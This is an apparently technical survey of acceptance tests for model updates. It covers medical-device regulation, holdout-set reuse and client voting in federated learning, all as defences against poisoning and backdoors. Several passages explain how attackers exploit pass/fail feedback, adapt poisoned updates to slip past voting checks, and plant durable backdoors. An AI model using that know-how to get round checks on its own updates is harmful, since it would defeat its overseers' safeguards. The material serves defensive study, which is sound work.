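Feng and colleagues tested the policies on simulated diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 points for both measures and 50 runs of each simulation. They designed the first simulation to provoke bio-creep. Each new proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between getting worse for ten time points and getting better for ten.

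The other two simulations in the table measured how much the policies slow honest learning. In one, the manufacturer retrained a simple model on a growing set of patient data. In the other, each proposal was 4 points better than the deployed model on both measures.

| Policy | Final specificity, steady decline | Final specificity, alternating | Average specificity, growing data | Average specificity, large improvements |
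|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (no updates) | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Blind (every update) | not shown | 71.2% | 92.8% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 77.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% | 77.8% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, Reset accepted about nine updates in 200 time points, and the software lost about 7 points on both measures. BAC and BABR accepted about one update each and lost roughly 1 point. Baseline did almost as well as these stricter policies here because the initial model was the best one available. Feng and colleagues left out Blind because it would end up with a useless model.

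In the second simulation, the initial model was poor and nearly every later version was better. Baseline accepted about 42 updates and let the software lose much of what it had gained. Reset ended slightly ahead of BAC and BABR. An operator who tested Reset only on data like this could easily conclude it was safe.

The policies with error guarantees did slow honest learning, but most of the delay came from testing at all. With growing data, average specificity was 4.9 points lower under Reset than under Blind, and BAC lowered it by only another 2.1 points. All the policies that allow updates ended at about 95% or 96%, because the gains from small improvements that a test missed carried over into later versions, until the total was large enough to detect. The final models were also almost equally good in the simulation with large improvements. (The text gives a difference of 4% between the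 final models under Reset and BABR, but the table of results shows none.)

BAC and BABR test each candidate on patient data collected after the manufacturer proposed it, which avoids repeatedly reusing the same holdout examples. But Feng and colleagues assume that the new data is representative of current patients, so an operator using either policy to defend against poisoning would need a separate, trusted source of new labelled examples.

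### Tolerance and update interval together

If the operator compares each candidate with the deployed model and updates it once every interval $\Delta$, the attacker can lower the score by at most $t/\Delta$ per unit of time. A smaller tolerance $t$ or a longer interval slows the attack, but each also affects honest updates. The table shows the minimum time an attacker needs to cause a measured loss of 10 points, and how often the test rejects an update that makes no real difference. The rejection rates assume a standard error of 0.4 points and a rule based on the measured loss alone.

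| Tolerance | Hourly updates | Daily updates | Weekly updates | Harmless updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks | 0.6% |
| 0.5 points | 20 hours | 20 days | 20 weeks | 11% |
| 0.1 points | 100 hours | 100 days | 100 weeks | 40% |

Halving the tolerance without rejecting more harmless updates takes a holdout set four times as large, for instance 8,000 examples instead of 2,000.

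A longer interval between updates doesn't cause more rejections, but it delays everything the model could learn. With weekly updates, the model may take up to a week to respond to a new kind of case, and another week if the test rejects the first candidate update. This delay may be acceptable for software that reads brain scans, since the disease changes slowly, but it would be a serious problem for a spam filter.

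A smaller tolerance cannot fully make up for a shorter interval. An operator who switches from daily to hourly updates and wants to keep the limit at 0.5 points a day would need a tolerance of about 0.02 points. But on a set of 2,000 examples, one answer is worth 0.05 points, so the test would reject any candidate with even one fewer correct answer. A fixed reference is more practical here because its limit does not depend on the number of updates. The operator could also deploy updates hourly but compare the latest model with the previous day's once a day, and roll back if it has lost more than 0.5 points.

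The total loss also depends on how often someone compares the current model with an old one. With daily updates and a tolerance of 0.5 points per update, the loss can reach 3.5 points if the comparisons are weekly and 45 points if they are three months apart.

### When the task itself changes

A fixed reference can block useful updates when the task changes. Suppose diagnostic software scored 90% when it entered service, and the operator rejects any update that scores below 88%. The hospitals then buy new scanners that produce slightly different images. On these images, the deployed model scores 80%, and the best model the manufacturer can train scores 86%. The test rejects the new model, so the hospitals keep using the one that scores 80%.

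The operator could retest the original model on images from the new scanners and use that result as the reference instead of its original score. If the original model also scores 80%, the limit falls to 78%, and the new model passes. But the cap is now much weaker, because a poisoned model that scores 79% would pass too. Also comparing each candidate with the deployed model would slow the attacker, who would need at least 16 updates to get from 86% to 78% with a tolerance of 0.5 points. To restore the original protection, the operator would have to make sure that the scanners caused the change, not an attacker, and then make the 86% model the new reference.

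BAC and BABR also depend on the task staying roughly the same. Feng and colleagues simulated software whose performance rose and fell over time. Each proposal was worse than the deployed model on average but better at certain moments, so BAC accepted bad updates that happened to look good when it tested them. Specificity ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for a model that never changed. Averaged over the whole period, the difference was smaller (68.7% against 71.1%).

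Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. In a defence against poisoning, this review would be a good time to choose a new reference.

### What the FDA requires

Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to agree on future updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on using these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version in August. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance is not binding, but that once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies.

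A plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications. In the December 2024 version, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the software, and whether software or people will carry out the updates.
- A protocol for developing, testing and deploying each modification. This covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and must include acceptance criteria set in advance. The test data has to be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.
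- An assessment of the benefits and risks, with a plan for reducing the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If an update is in the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can deploy it without another submission but must keep records.

An update that fails the performance criteria has to stay out of service, at least temporarily. The FDA regards the failure as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change that deviates from the plan will probably need a new submission before the manufacturer can deploy it. Deploying it without a required submission could lead to seizure of the product or a court injunction. But a manufacturer that decides against a planned update does not violate the plan, so it can presumably discard the failed update and keep the deployed version.

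Whether a plan prevents bio-creep depends largely on its acceptance criteria. A minimum sensitivity and specificity would cap the total loss, while a requirement that each update be "not much worse than the previous version" would let losses add up. The FDA could notice the second kind of requirement before it authorises the plan. It does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, though a later submission for the same device has to summarise them.

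US law also requires a fixed reference when a new device is compared with an existing one. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, a route called 510(k). If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any updates under the plan. An updated version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. This prevents small losses from adding up unreviewed across a chain of devices, but it does not limit the losses from updates between submissions.

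Regulators are still extending these rules. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how other agencies could adopt change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. That month, the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which sets no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

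According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator, the NMPA, does not allow medical devices to keep learning while in use. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data must compare the new version's performance with a fixed reference, the last registered version. If the difference is statistically significant, the manufacturer must submit the update for review. Otherwise, it can manage the change itself.

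Small losses are therefore noticed once their total is statistically significant, but the size of that total depends on the number of test cases. With 2,000 cases and a standard error of 0.4 points, a loss of about 0.8 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. With 200 similar cases, the loss would need to be about 2.5 points. A manufacturer that tests on fewer patients has more room to make its software worse, unless the regulator also requires a minimum number.

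## Model release testing: how often one holdout set can be used

The delays calculated for medical software assume that the operator tests every candidate on a fresh holdout set. Labelled examples are expensive, so most operators would rather reuse one set. But every decision to accept or reject a candidate reveals a little about the set, and someone who chooses later candidates based on earlier decisions can end up with a poor model that passes the test. Software teams that test each new version of a model before release have the same problem, and researchers have worked out how many labelled examples a set needs to remain reliable over a given number of tests.

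### How decisions reveal the holdout set

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine learning competitions where entrants can see the test questions but not the answers. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers and learns only whether each list got at least half of them right. The lists that did are right about 50.6% of the time on average. The attacker then answers each question by majority vote among those lists. The small advantages add up, and a rough calculation gives the final list a score of about 61%. On new questions, it would do no better than guessing.

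Attackers can also exploit a holdout set without seeing its examples, using only the pass or fail results. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who learns only whether each model passed. The holdout set had 100 examples, and the developer started from the best possible model, so no change could improve it. The developer altered one irrelevant coefficient at a time and, whenever a change passed, kept pushing that coefficient in the same direction. Over 50 tests, each with a 10% error level, the operator approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Some of these errors would have happened without any adaptation,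 because the chance of wrongly approving at least one model grows with the number of tests.

### Writing the acceptance condition

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that calculates how many labels a series of tests needs. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change that programmers make to shared code, and ease.ml/ci does this for models. A team can set test conditions based on the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy, and the share of predictions that differ between the two. For example, the team can require a new model to be at least 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one and to differ from it on fewer than 10% of predictions.

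1. The team writes the condition and chooses a margin of measurement error, a reliability such as 99.9%, and the number of models it expects to test.
2. The system calculates how many labelled examples this takes, and the team supplies them.
3. Whenever a developer submits a model, the system measures the quantities in the condition and calculates a confidence interval for each.
4. The model passes if the condition holds throughout the interval and fails if it holds nowhere in it. If the result is unclear, the model passes or fails depending on a setting that the team chose in advance.
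5. After the planned number of tests, the system asks for a new set. The developers can then use the old one in their own work.

Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues (2020), in *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning*, later built this kind of testing into existing development tools.

An operator defending against poisoning would want unclear results to count as failures, as under the stricter rule in the first section's example. The operator would also require any loss to be smaller than the tolerance, instead of requiring a gain of 2 points, which routine retraining rarely brings.

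### Labels needed for 32 tests

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average measured on a random sample is far from the true average. To measure one model's accuracy to within $\epsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

labels. The following figures are arithmetic from this formula, for a margin of 1 point and a failure probability of 0.001:

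- **One model** needs about 38,000 labels.
- **32 models fixed in advance** need about 55,000, because each measurement can use only a thirty-second of the failure probability.
- **32 models chosen after seeing each pass or fail** need about 149,000. The second model can depend on the first answer, so there are two possibilities for it, then four for the third, and so on. This makes about 4.3 billion possible models, and the simple worst-case bound divides the failure probability among all of them.

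The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible models, so each additional test adds only about 3,500 labels. A fresh holdout set for each of the 32 tests would need about 1.8 million labels in total.

Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version of the formula, which gives slightly lower numbers. These are their figures for 32 tests with 99.9% reliability:

| Margin of error | Accuracy, no feedback | Accuracy, full feedback | Gain over old model, no feedback | Gain over old model, full feedback |
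|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,075 | 5,818 | 8,854 | 23,826 |
| 2.5 points | 8,299 | 23,271 | 35,414 | 95,302 |
| 1 point | 51,868 | 145,443 | 221,333 | 595,633 |

Measuring a gain takes about four times as many labels because the system measures both accuracies separately, each to within half the margin. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests reasonable, since two to four engineers could label that many examples in a day. By that standard, measuring gains to within 1 point is impractical without a better method.

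With full feedback, developers learn immediately whether their model passed. With no feedback, the system accepts every submission and emails the result to someone outside the development team. A partial setting reports failures but retires the set as soon as a model passes. Until then, developers have seen only failures, so only one model is possible at each step. The set therefore needs no more labels than it would with no feedback, although it may be retired before all 32 tests are done. This setting suits pass conditions that models rarely meet, such as a gain of 10 points.

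When retraining is routine, most candidates should pass, so an operator could instead retire the set at the first rejection. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a more flexible method, SparseValidate, which limits the number of failures. If the operator retires the set at the third rejection, for example, there are only 5,488 possible models over 32 tests. By the formula above, this takes about 81,000 labels instead of 149,000. However, an attacker could use up one set after another by causing rejections.

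### Labelling only the disagreements

Examples on which both models give the same answer do not affect the comparison, so the system can run both models on unlabelled examples and ask for labels only where they disagree. It can also use a tighter bound than Hoeffding's, because the difference between the models' scores varies less when most examples contribute zero.

Renggli and colleagues calculate the holdout size needed for 32 tests when no more than 10% of predictions change and the team wants a 1-point margin with 99.99% reliability. The set needs 29,000 examples with no feedback or 67,000 with full feedback, compared with 267,000 and 642,000 under the basic method. Labelling only the disagreements reduces the work to 2,188 labels per model, or about three hours at five seconds each. That figure excludes the allowance for 32 tests, which raises it to about 2,900 labels per model without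 feedback and 6,800 with full feedback.

A trial of the system used eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in messages. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labels to measure gains to within 2 points, but the organisers had published only 5,509. Those were enough because consecutive models differed on at most 10% of predictions. The system kept the seventh model in service instead of the eighth, consistent with their accuracy on the test data. The developers had received no feedback while building the models, so the trial did not show how well the system works against someone who adapts to its feedback.

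### The Ladder mechanism

Under the simple worst-case bound, a competition with thousands of submissions needs a very large holdout set. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for this situation. It stores the best score so far and replaces it only if a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step $\eta$. In that case, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score and learns only that the submission did not improve on it by enough.

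With steps of 1 point, the best score can improve only about 100 times. The number of possible histories therefore grows much more slowly than if every answer could go either way. For $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

whatever strategy the entrant uses. If entrants see precise scores for every submission, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

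This guarantee is useful mainly for long series of submissions. With 1-point steps, a sampling error of 1 point and a failure probability of 0.001, the Ladder's formula requires about 4.9 million labels for 32 submissions, far more than the 149,000 required for pass-or-fail answers. For 10,000 submissions, it requires 7.8 million, while the simple bound requires 35 million. In practice, the Ladder can work with far fewer labels. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, an attack using random answers caused only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the site's own method.

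The guarantee covers only the best score, and an entrant with several accounts can get around it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Multiple accounts matter less for an acceptance test, because it evaluates only one series of candidates, however many accounts the attacker uses to send data.

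An operator could use the Ladder as an acceptance rule by deploying only candidates that beat the best score so far by a set margin. This would prevent measured losses from adding up, as they do in bio-creep, but it would also reject updates that only keep pace with changing data. The Ladder's guarantee does not apply to a test that tolerates small losses, because passes and failures can alternate indefinitely.

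### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. Thresholdout also adds a little noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to learn about individual holdout examples.

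In one experiment, the 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples all had random labels, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst chose features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets. With an ordinary holdout set, a model built from 500 such features appeared to be over 63% accurate. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find informative features.

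While the budget lasts, every answer is close to the truth with high probability. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them involve overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that 32 questions, with an error of 1 point, a failure probability of 0.001 and a budget of one, would require a holdout set of about 180 million examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise than the proof requires.

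The guarantee holds even if the training data is poisoned. But poisoned data can create a large gap between the training and holdout scores, and each such gap can use up part of the budget. An attacker could therefore exhaust the budget without getting a bad model accepted.

### Approving a long series of changes

Later methods try to approve more good updates with fewer labels. Feng and colleagues (2022) start with a fixed budget for the chance of approving any unacceptable change, and divide it among the possible histories. When a change passes, its share goes to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive models' predictions. Their most powerful method requires the developer to describe a series of updates in advance, which suits an operator who always retrains in the same way.

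The comparison of the methods used 15 tests on a set of 800 examples. Dividing the budget equally led to an average of two approvals. The average rose to 4.5 with passing on unused shares, 5 with allowing for similarity, and 5.5 with using the planned updates. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with planned updates and 0.75 with equal shares. When the simulated developer tried to exploit the test set, all these methods kept the chance of a bad approval to 10%.

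Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, remove the need to fix the number of tests in advance. Their method, REUSE, is meant for AI agents that modify themselves and check each modification on the same benchmark. With one candidate per round, the error level for test $t$ after $p$ acceptances is

$$\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The last term in the denominator counts the possible histories. The other terms keep the total below $\alpha$ however long the series continues, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every accepted change is a real improvement. In 200-round experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

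The test becomes stricter over time, which could be a problem for an operator with a small set. Suppose the set has 2,000 examples, $\alpha$ is 5%, and 3.2% of answers change between right and wrong, as in the first section's example. By the formula in the paper, the smallest reliably detectable improvement is about 1.3 points for the first candidate. For the 32nd, after 16 acceptances, it is about 3.4 points, which is impossible because the improvement can't exceed 3.2 points even if every changed answer goes from wrong to right.

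Separate tolerances for critical classes or known attacks can also make a holdout set less reusable. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection weakens when users can rank models by different combinations of criteria. The number of examples needed can then grow with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\log k$. In simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker's model came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials when feedback covered separate criteria, and in 49% when it covered only the overall score. To limit feedback, an operator could test many criteria but report only one overall pass or fail.

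Reuse of test sets by honest developers has generally done less harm than worst-case theory suggests. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) explains that models built for the same benchmark often make similar predictions, which leaves less chance variation to exploit. Having many possible classes can also reduce the bias from reuse, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes the assumption of an adversarial developer as the main limitation of ease.ml/ci's analysis, but that assumption is reasonable for a defence against poisoning.

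### Keeping the set and the results secret

An attacker who obtained the holdout examples could add correctly labelled copies of them to the training data. A candidate model that memorised the copies would score almost perfectly on the holdout set but could do much worse on other data. The operator should restrict access to the holdout set and remove close matches to its examples from new training data.

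Exact scores should also stay secret. On a holdout set of 2,000 examples, accuracy has 2,001 possible values, so one score can reveal as much information as 11 pass-or-fail results. Even an accuracy figure in public release notes could help an attacker.

The decision whether to release an update is harder to hide, because the attacker can use the product and see whether its answers change. Releasing updates at irregular times, or combining several batches in one update, would make it harder to tell which batch passed. But these measures may not hide every decision, so it is safer to choose the size of the holdout set as if the attacker had full feedback.

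### When the attacker controls only some of the training data

The worst-case guarantees apply to poisoning under two conditions stated by Sun and colleagues. The holdout set must be a random sample independent of the data used to develop the models, and it may influence later candidates only through earlier decisions. If both conditions hold, the candidates can come from any procedure, including training on poisoned data, so the guarantees still apply when an attacker adapts the poison to each decision.

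None of these studies shows how easily such an attacker could exploit a reused set. In the attacks above, the attacker directly chooses each model or list of answers. A poisoner controls only some of the training examples, and the candidate also depends on the clean examples and random variation in training. This probably makes small quirks of the holdout set much harder to exploit, so 149,000 labels may be far more than the operator needs.

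Reusing a holdout set can help the defender. If every test uses a fresh set, an attacker can repeat a harmful update until it passes by luck. If the set is reused, a nearly identical update gets nearly the same score as before, so the attacker has to find a different way to do the damage.

Like any acceptance test, these methods still need a clean, current holdout set, and benign drift can make a set outdated long before the operator has used it 32 times.

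## Federated learning: clients vote on each new global model

A representative holdout set is especially hard to get when the operator never sees the training data. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current global model to a few clients. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, called an update. The server averages these updates to produce the next global model. It may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update, so the server can't check what any one client sent. A single malicious client can then plant a backdoor in one round.

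*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the clients run the acceptance test themselves. Together, the clients hold a large, varied set of labelled examples, most of which the attacker has never seen.

### How the clients vote

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate for the next global model.
2. It chooses $n$ clients at random and sends them the candidate and the last $\ell+1$ accepted models.
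3. Each client runs all these models on its own data and counts the errors for every class.
4. The client works out how the errors changed from each accepted model to the next, and from the latest accepted model to the candidate.
5. If the candidate's change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject it.
6. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and keeps the old model. Otherwise, the candidate becomes the new global model and joins the history.

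In the main experiments, ten clients voted, the history covered 20 earlier changes, and five votes against a new global model were enough to reject it. Sending that history takes about 200 MB per client, although Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB.

### Comparing errors class by class

For each class $y$, the client measures two kinds of error. One is the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but get another label, and the other is the share that wrongly get the label $y$. If $e_y(f)$ is either of these for model $f$, the change from model $f$ to its successor $f'$ is

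$$v_y = e_y(f) - e_y(f').$$

With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers for each pair of successive models.

Overall accuracy can hide a targeted change, as it did with SpamBayes. Suppose a client has 500 images, and the candidate mislabels eight more cars as birds but gets eight more images of other things right. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the client finds eight more errors on cars and eight more images wrongly labelled as birds. If these counts normally change by only one or two images per round, the candidate stands out.

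Comparing errors between successive models also allows for differences between clients. A client with blurry photos of cats will find many errors on cats with every model, but these largely cancel out in the comparison.

The client measures how unusual a change is by calculating its local outlier factor, which compares the distance from a point to its nearest neighbours with the distances among those neighbours. A factor near 1 is typical, and a factor of 4 means roughly that the point is four times as far away as expected. With a history of 20 changes, the client uses the ten nearest neighbours. It votes to reject if the candidate's factor is higher than the average factor of the last five accepted updates.

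This rule is strict for a client on its own, since a harmless update can easily be a little more unusual than the recent average. Voting compensates for that strictness. If ten clients each wrongly rejected 20% of clean models, and their mistakes were independent, at least five would reject the same clean model only about 3% of the time.

### Detection rates on two image datasets

Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3,550 clients. A single attacking client made the CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of a striped background as birds, and made the FEMNIST model mislabel an entire class. None of the voters had images containing the backdoor, so they could detect it only from its side effects on ordinary images.

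The model had stabilised before the attacks, and the clients had a clean history to compare with. The table shows how often the clients made mistakes when the server did not vote. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Earlier changes in the history | CIFAR-10, clean models rejected | CIFAR-10, poisoned models accepted | FEMNIST, clean models rejected | FEMNIST, poisoned models accepted |
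|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a history of 20, the server alone also caught every attack, but it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean CIFAR-10 models.

The results depend heavily on the length of the history. With a history of only ten changes, the FEMNIST clients accepted every model, clean or poisoned. An operator would have had no sign that the defence was failing. Andreina and colleagues chose a length of 20 after seeing these results. An operator with a different task would have to find a suitable length without knowing what attacks to expect.

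They also tested an attacker who knew the rule and adjusted the poisoned update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. Clients and server voting together caught all of these attacks. The clients alone missed 11% in one of the three data splits, and the server alone missed a third in two of them. These rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each setting had only about nine attacks. If all nine were caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

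BaFFLe did worse in a later test reported in *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes a competing defence. It failed to stop an attack designed to keep the poisoned model close to a normal one, and the backdoor then worked 80% of the time. BaFFLe had 30 clean rounds to build its history, but the model was less mature than in the original experiments, and Andreina and colleagues had warned that error rates fluctuate more at that stage. *CrowdGuard* also disputes the assumption that a backdoor changes the labels a model gives to ordinary inputs. If an attacker avoids this side effect, the voters have no change to detect.

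Even an imperfect vote can delay an attacker considerably. Suppose 5% of attempts get through, the attacker controls one client out of 100, and the server picks ten clients per round. The attacker is then picked every ten rounds on average and needs about 200 rounds to succeed. With 3,550 clients, this rises to about 7,100 rounds. An attacker with ten clients would need only about a tenth as long. Secure aggregation prevents the server from identifying who sent a rejected update, so the attacker can keep trying.

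### Dishonest voters and unusual clients

Malicious voters can approve poisoned models or block clean ones. If there are $m$ of them and honest voters never make mistakes, the threshold has to satisfy

$$m < q \leq n - m.$$

With ten voters, three of them malicious, any threshold from four to seven works if the honest clients all vote correctly. But honest clients make mistakes, especially if they have few examples of the affected classes. In tests where the attackers knew the rule, up to half of the clients failed to notice a poisoned model. From this, Andreina and colleagues estimate that a group of ten can tolerate up to three malicious voters.

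That estimate seems slightly optimistic, because it leaves out honest clients who reject clean models. Suppose that half of the honest voters recognise a poisoned model and 20% wrongly reject a clean one. With two malicious voters, a clean model gets up to 3.6 votes against it on average and a poisoned one gets four, so a threshold of four barely works. With three malicious voters, no threshold works, because a clean model can get 4.4 votes against it and a poisoned one gets only 3.5.

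The server draws new voters every round, so an attacker can wait for a round with more malicious voters than usual. If 10% of all clients are malicious, a random group of ten voters will include at least three malicious ones about 7% of the time, or roughly once every 14 rounds.

Averaging the clients' scores instead of counting votes would give a lying client more influence. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, Assumpcao and Villas (2025) have clients report the global model's loss on their own data, and restore the last approved model if the average rises by more than 25%. Nine clients evaluated each model in their experiments, so if eight reported the usual loss, the ninth could force a rollback by reporting more than 3.25 times that amount. The limit is also relative to the last approved model, so small increases in loss can accumulate, as in bio-creep. Ten accepted rounds could multiply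 the loss by more than nine. The system recovered well from crude attacks by one of 12 clients, but they did not test backdoors.

When clients' data differ widely, honest voters may disagree about the same model, which makes false reports harder to detect. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that scoring each class separately reduces this problem. In one test, half of each client's images came from a single class, and the clients reported how a model's loss had changed for each class. Reports from clients with different main classes were almost as similar as reports from clients with the same one (an average distance of 0.0128, against 0.0126). When clients instead gave one score for all their data, the main class dominated the score, and clients with different main classes disagreed.

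### Rejecting individual updates

Kabir and colleagues object that voting on whole models lets attackers stop the training. If one poisoned update is enough to get a candidate rejected, the server makes progress only in rounds without an active attacker. With ten contributors per round and 10% of clients malicious, about 35% of rounds have no attacker, so training takes nearly three times as long. With 40% malicious, only about one round in 165 has no attacker.

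FLShield tests small combinations of similar updates, judges each by the class on which it performs worst, and keeps the best ones. With 40% of clients malicious, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 66% to under 2%. Malicious voters who knew the method had only limited success. In *FIDELIS* (2025), clients vote on every update separately, and an update counts only if a majority approves it. These methods keep honest clients' updates when a round also contains malicious ones, but the server or the voters have to see more than the combined model. CrowdGuard addresses this by running the checks inside secure hardware.

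An older approach leaves the testing to the server. Fang, Cao and colleagues adapted RONI to client updates in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). The server measures how each update affects either the error rate or the loss on a small holdout set, then drops the most harmful updates. It drops as many as the largest number of malicious clients the operator expects.

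The experiment used handwritten digits, 100 clients (20 of them malicious) and a holdout set of 100 examples. The attackers aimed to raise the overall error rate. The server combined the remaining updates by one of three rules designed to resist outliers. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours, the trimmed mean drops extreme values before averaging, and the median takes the middle value for each weight. The table shows the final error rates.

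| Combination rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Rejection by error | Rejection by loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Rejection by loss worked better than rejection by error, probably because an update can make the model less confident in the right answers without changing any of them. Neither method was reliable, and with the median, rejection by error made the model worse, which can happen when the server drops honest updates. Fang and colleagues also warn that both methods slow learning, as the original RONI can.

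Their experiments revealed a more basic problem for any test that compares each model with the last one. When they attacked every round, the training error still fell until the model stopped improving, so there was never a sudden rise to trigger a rollback. The attack limited how much the model improved, so even choosing the best model from the entire run didn't solve the problem. With Krum, a neural network that would have reached an error rate of 10% got no lower than 69%.

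### When the history is already poisoned

BaFFLe's voters assume that the accepted models in the history are clean. If a poisoned model is accepted, later models can keep the backdoor without any unusual change in their errors. An honest update that removed the backdoor might look suspicious, because it would reverse the backdoor's side effects all at once.

A poisoned model in the history can also make the rule more lenient. Suppose that, on one client's data, four of the last five accepted updates had an outlier factor of 1 and a poisoned one had a factor of 6. The average is 2 instead of 1, so until the poisoned update drops out of the last five, the client will accept updates twice as unusual as before.

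Andreina and colleagues tested attacks that begin before the defence does. They trained a model from scratch, planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, and started the voting after about 500 rounds. The early backdoors faded quickly, on CIFAR-10 within about one round, because the model was still changing fast. The voters then caught all but one of the later attacks. This is reassuring about poisoning early in training, but not about a mature model that already has a lasting backdoor.

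Backdoors have since become more durable. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack called Chameleon whose effects continue after the attackers leave. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoors weakened quickly at first but could then persist at a lower level for hundreds of rounds. The most persistent one never settled below a 20% success rate in the 919 rounds after the attack stopped. An operator who discovers such a backdoor cannot rely on further honest training to remove it, and may have to restore a model from before the attack. BaFFLe's history of 21 models may not go back far enough to include one.

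BaFFLe's published tests used attacks that replace the model in a single step. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes a slower attack, in which malicious clients build up a backdoor over many rounds, as more realistic. If each step of a slow attack passed, the 20 changes in the history would eventually all come from the attack, and further steps of the same kind would look normal.

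*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) proposes a partial remedy called FedMAST. When a round looks suspicious, the server combines the updates more cautiously and leaves the round out of the history it uses to judge later ones. Similarly, when three or four clients vote to reject a model, just short of the threshold, BaFFLe's server could accept the model but keep it out of the history. Voters could also compare each candidate's class-by-class errors with a fixed reference, so that small changes in the same direction would eventually become noticeable.

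### Recent tests of scoring on clean data

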